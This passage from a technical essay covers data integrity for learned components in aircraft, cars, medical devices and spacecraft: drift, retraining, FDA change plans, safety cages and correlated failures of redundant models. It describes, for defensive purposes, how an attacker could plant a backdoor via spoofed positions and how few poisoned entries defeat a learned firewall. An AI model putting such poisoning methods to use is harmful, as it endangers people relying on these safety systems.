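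A more serious gap lies between the documents on quality and those on security. The two subjects are divided between ED-324/ARP6983 and its separate report, between Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act, and, for car makers, between ISO/PAS 8800 and Regulation No. 155. In a large company, different departments will probably read the two sets of documents. The quality department may treat an unlabelled runway as an accident and correct it, while the security department looks for intruders on the network. An annotator who makes harmful errors on purpose could get past both. Somebody has to compare each annotator's errors to see whether they form a pattern, and each department could easily assume that the other does it.

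Regulators and standards bodies use "integrity" in different senses. EASA uses the narrow sense in its data quality requirements, while CEN/CLC/JTC 21 defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is closer to the broad sense. A supplier could truthfully certify a data set's integrity to one customer but not to another, so a buyer should ask which definition the certificate uses.

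## Keeping data integrity after deployment

Regulators approve a learned component using data collected before its approval. Afterwards, airports change their lights, airlines open new routes and camera lenses get scratched, but the training data stay the same. Engineers call this growing mismatch "drift". It can make a data set unfit for its function even if no one alters a file, so the data lose integrity in the broad sense but keep it in the narrow sense.

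### Detecting conditions outside the data

EASA expects a system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution. A range check tests a single input, for instance whether the approach angle is between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees. A distribution check tests many inputs together, for instance whether low sun still accounts for about 2% of approaches. EASA also asks for checks on the outputs and on the component's estimated confidence in them. The system must record the results so that the developer can look for drift and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

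Range checks need numerical limits. For their self-parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance divide fog into five bands by visibility, with the worst band below 60 metres. They also use software to refine the limits from simulated drives, but some of the resulting rules conflict. One rule can place a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain outside the domain while another places it inside, so people should check such rules before a car relies on them.

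Distribution checks can give early warning of a rising miss rate. An airline with 600,000 approaches a year flies about 1,640 a day. If a new timetable doubles the share flown in low sun from 2% to 4%, the daily count of low-sun approaches rises from about 33 to 66, which the airline should notice within days. If the runway detector misses the runway on 1% of low-sun approaches and on no others, its overall miss rate rises from 2 to 4 in 10,000, or from about 10 to 20 misses a month. An airline that relied on counting misses would notice the change much later. Distribution checks cover only the conditions that somebody has listed.

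Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but such detectors raise false alarms. SMIRK's anomaly detector, for example, removed most false detections but also rejected a road worker in some images.

*WAPP* (2026) measures this trade-off for a web application firewall, a program that screens what visitors send to a website. The firewall learns what ordinary entries look like and blocks anything else. In a username field, for example, it allows a special character only if a minimum share of past entries contained it. The researchers varied that share and tested the field with legitimate usernames, real attacks and harmless probes that resemble attacks:

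| Minimum share of past entries | Legitimate usernames blocked | Attacks blocked | Harmless probes let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28 of 43 | 13 of 13 | 0 of 4 |
| 20% | 13 of 43 | 13 of 13 | 1 of 4 |
| 10% | 0 of 43 | 13 of 13 | 2 of 4 |

The 10% setting looks best, but the samples are small. Zero false alarms among 43 usernames is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 6.7%, and 13 blocked attacks are consistent with a system that misses up to a fifth of attacks. A runway-display monitor with a 6.7% false-alarm rate would switch off guidance on about 110 good approaches a day at that airline.

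### Data gathered in service as a way in

The obvious remedy for drift is to retrain the model on data collected in service. Aircraft can record thousands of approaches, and engineers can then label the images by using the aircraft's recorded position to calculate where the runway should have appeared.

Training on data recorded in operation lets outsiders influence a development process that may have been closed to them. An attacker without access to the stored images can put an object beside a runway and broadcast false satellite signals, so that the aircraft records the object with a wrong position. The labels calculated from that position will then be wrong whenever the object is in view, which is how an attacker plants a backdoor. At ten images a second, 25 seconds of film contain 250 such images.

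The three documented poisoning attacks on real services all exploited systems that learned from public input. *WAPP* shows how few malicious entries such an attack can need. The researchers trained the username field on 990 ordinary entries and added attacks that they assumed had already slipped past an existing firewall. With about two attacks in the training data, the field let through an average of 17% of test attacks. With five it let through half, and with ten, all of them. It still accepted every legitimate username in the test, so users would have noticed nothing wrong.

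A later test applied seven checks to a larger set of 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned records. For example, the checks discard entries from sources with several suspicious requests and require evidence from at least 50 internet addresses over at least 12 hours.

| Measure | No filter | Older method from 2003 | All seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks let through (a) | 35% | 29% | 9% |
| Learned rules that let through at least one attack (b) | 73% | 55% | 11% |
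| Resilience, 1 − 2ab/(a + b) | 53% | 62% | 90% |

Resilience rose to 90% even though 40 of the 116 poisoned records passed the filters on individual records. Some checks act later, by refusing to create a rule from too little evidence or by restricting the characters a rule allows. The most valuable check was the 90% minimum for special characters, and resilience fell to 77% without it. This minimum also stopped an attacker who used 60 addresses and waited out the 12 hours, because the attacker's character never appeared in more than half of the entries.

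With its default defences on, the firewall blocked every test attack even when up to 10% of the data was poisoned, but it also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in the test. The experiment used test websites instead of real traffic, and text fields are much simpler than images.

The runway team could copy some of the checks, such as requiring evidence from many aircraft, airports and days, but not the 90% minimum. Snow and low sun appear in only a few per cent of approaches, so a rule that accepts only common features would discard the images the team needs for its update.

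### A controlled update

Suppose the team wants to add a year of low-sun approaches to the detector's training data. A careful update could go like this:

1. The team freezes the current version by signing the images, labels, settings and parameters under one version number. If somebody later finds poison, the team can go back to the last clean version. Deleting the poisoned images alone would not remove what the model has learned from them.
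2. It keeps the new images in a separate store while it screens them. It compares the labels with surveyed runway positions and a second source of the aircraft's position, limits how many images any one airport or annotator can contribute, and runs its poison filters. Then it recounts the 64 combinations of conditions.
3. It retrains with the same program and settings, so that the data are the only planned change.
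4. It compares the old and new models in every combination, on approaches that neither has used in training.
5. It revises the safety case, because the old test results belong to the old parameters.
6. It installs the new model on a few aircraft first and keeps the old parameter file ready, so that technicians can restore it. They check the files after each installation, since the A400M accident began with a failed one.

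The fourth step can reveal harm that a total hides. At a miss rate near 1 in 10,000, an ordinary test contains too few misses for a comparison, so the team might use deliberately difficult approaches:

| Conditions | Approaches | Old model missed | New model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun, dry asphalt | 500 | 15 | 3 |
| Night, snow-covered concrete | 500 | 2 | 9 |
| The other 62 combinations | 31,000 | 60 | 58 |
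| Total | 32,000 | 77 | 70 |

The new model is better overall but seems worse on snow at night. If no approach was missed by both models, they disagree on 11 approaches, and the new model was wrong on 9 of them. If the models were equally good, the new one would do at least this badly about 3% of the time. This is weak evidence because the team looked at 64 combinations, and one or two could look this bad by chance. The team should test both models on more snowy nights before releasing anything.

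For the safety case, the team can run the new model on recordings from routine flights. The airline flies 29,960 approaches, as many as in the original test, in about 18 days. But recordings from 18 days in July would include no snow, and the approaches would share weather and runways, so the team also needs recordings from other seasons and from runways it has not used to choose between models.

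EASA indicates how much work a developer must repeat after four kinds of change:

| Change | Data work | Training work |
|---|---|---|
| New installation of the same function | Collect, label and prepare data for the changed conditions | Repeat most of it |
| New application | Repeat all of it | Repeat all of it |
| New development environment | No new collection or labelling | Repeat all of it |
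| New onboard computer | No new collection or labelling | None expected |

Retraining the runway detector for changed conditions is closest to the case in the first row. The developer can keep its data quality requirements but has to show again that the data meet them.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, a medical device maker can have much of this process approved in advance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks for a plan with three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The 2025 edition keeps all three. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the protocol also covers when and how widely the maker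 will roll out an update to devices already in use.

The maker of a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might plan to retrain it for a new brand of X-ray machine. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one at three hospitals that supplied no training data. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another submission to the FDA. If it fails and the maker releases it anyway, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could have it seized. Significant changes that the plan does not list, and changes to the plan itself, will probably need a new submission.

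The main advantage of a plan is that the maker sets the pass mark before seeing the results, which would have made a slip like SMIRK's 3% limit less likely. The law also guards against a series of small declines. When a company seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan, it must compare against the version the FDA authorised, without later changes made under the plan.

A plan protects less against poisoning. The FDA reviews how the maker will collect and screen future data, but it does not normally review each new data set before the retrained model is released. If poisoned scans get through the screening and the model passes its performance tests, as a model with a backdoor usually would, the maker can release it while fully complying with the plan.

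### Why EASA excludes learning in operation

EASA's Issue 2 covers only models whose parameters stay frozen after approval. A developer can retrain a model on the ground and seek approval for the result, but the model cannot keep learning in flight. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) attributes this restriction to the difficulty of providing assurance for "ever-changing software". Learning in operation is incompatible with current certification processes, and allowing it would require large changes to the regulations.

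If 100 aircraft each updated their own runway detector once a day, they would produce 36,500 models a year. Testing each model on 29,960 approaches would take about 1.1 billion approaches a year. Successive versions would be similar, so some test evidence might carry over, but the developer would need a way to show how much. The developer would also have no frozen version of the data to inspect, and nobody would have time to screen new images before the model learned from them.

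The drawback of this exclusion is that a frozen model stays wrong about new conditions until the next update. In the meantime, the aircraft depends on its monitors and on pilots who know when not to use the display.

### A safety cage around the learned component

Engineers can also design the system so that less depends on the data. In a safety cage, a conventional program monitors the learned component and takes over before the system reaches a dangerous state. The European space-engineering *Machine learning handbook* (ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, 2024) gives guidelines for using trained models inside such a cage, but it does not apply to software in Category A, the most critical class. The idea predates modern machine learning, and the handbook cites a similar "safety bag" in the railway signalling system Elektra, described in 1991.

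The handbook's rule of thumb for F1 scores also suggests why a cage is necessary. F1 combines the share of objects a model finds with the share of its reports that are right. The handbook considers a score above 0.9 very good but says the acceptable level depends on the application. A detector that misses a tenth of all objects and is wrong in a tenth of its reports scores 0.9, and no safety assessment would allow a critical function to fail that often without other protection.

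ECSS distinguishes warning states from catastrophic ones. Suppose a cargo spacecraft uses a camera and a neural network to steer towards a space station, and its thrusters can slow it by *a* = 0.02 metres per second every second. At a distance *d*, it can still stop in time only if its speed *v* satisfies

v ≤ √(2ad)

At 100 metres the limit is 2 metres per second, and any higher speed is catastrophic. The designers could start the warning state at 80% of the limit, or 1.6 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 64 metres, which leaves 36 metres, or about 22 seconds, for a conventional program to start braking.

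This cage contains no training data. It works whether the network's error comes from glare, a bad label or a backdoor, as long as a separate instrument, such as a laser rangefinder, measures the distance. If the network supplied the distance and overestimated how far away the station was, the cage would use the same wrong value.

EASA likewise suggests monitoring the component's output and switching to a traditional backup when necessary, possibly with requirements for independence between the two. It accepts such measures where a developer cannot fully meet the objectives on learning or explainability. They do not make up for gaps in the safety assessment or information security, so the developer must still address data poisoning, even with an excellent monitor.

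### Would a good enough monitor replace the model?

Banks and Ashmore's warning applies here too: a monitor that could judge every output might make the model unnecessary.

A monitor does not have to judge every output. The docking cage cannot find the docking port in an image, but it can detect that the spacecraft is moving too fast to stop. It allows harmless mistakes, such as a slow approach that is slightly off course and has to start again. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one.

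A monitor works only where dangerous outputs have something simple in common. A rule based on speed and distance is enough to prevent a collision, but no equally simple rule can detect that a camera has missed a pedestrian. The runway monitor falls between these cases, since it can detect a missing runway but not that a reported runway is 20 metres too far to the left. For errors that a monitor cannot detect, safety still depends on the training data and the tests.

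A monitor that raises many false alarms can also destroy the benefit it is meant to protect. If the runway display switched off as often as the strictest firewall setting blocked usernames, pilots would lose it on two out of three approaches.

### Two models trained on the same data

Where no conventional check exists, designers may add a second learned model and raise the alarm only if both miss the runway. If each misses 1 runway in 10,000 and they fail independently, both miss it in

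1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million approaches.

Models trained on the same images do not fail independently, because they tend to find the same conditions difficult. If condition *i* makes up a share wᵢ of approaches and each model misses a fraction pᵢ of them, the chance that both miss is

P(both) = Σ wᵢpᵢ²

If two models have the same miss rate in each condition, and their misses are independent within each condition, the probability that both miss is never smaller than the square of their average miss rate. It equals that square only if every condition is equally difficult. Suppose both models miss runways only in low sun, which occurs in 2% of approaches, and each misses 0.5% of those. Each model then misses 0.02 × 0.005 = 1 in 10,000 overall. But both miss in 0.02 × 0.005² = 1 in 2 million approaches, 50 times as often as they would if their misses were independent across all approaches.

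Even this calculation assumes that chance alone decides which low-sun approaches each model misses. Labels that mark certain runways in glare as "not visible" can make both models miss the very same ones. Safety engineers use β for the share of failures that have a common cause. With β = 0.5 and an individual miss rate *p*, the chance that both miss is roughly

βp = 0.5 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 20,000

| How the two models fail | Both miss the runway |
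|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 100 million approaches |
| Same difficult condition, otherwise independently | 1 in 2 million |
| Half of all misses have a common cause | 1 in 20,000 |

In the last case, the second model only halves the miss rate. Changing the network design does little to help, because the gaps and wrong labels are in the data. The two models should share fewer failures if the second uses another kind of sensor, such as an infrared camera, and labels from people who have not seen the first set, although thick fog could still block both cameras' view. Comparing the models' outputs in service cannot detect a mistake when both models make it.

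The team could estimate β by counting how often both models miss, but misses are rare. A model that misses the runway on 1 approach in 10,000 would miss it about ten times in 100,000 approaches, which is two months of flying for the airline. If the second model also missed five of those ten, β could still be anywhere between about 19% and 81%.
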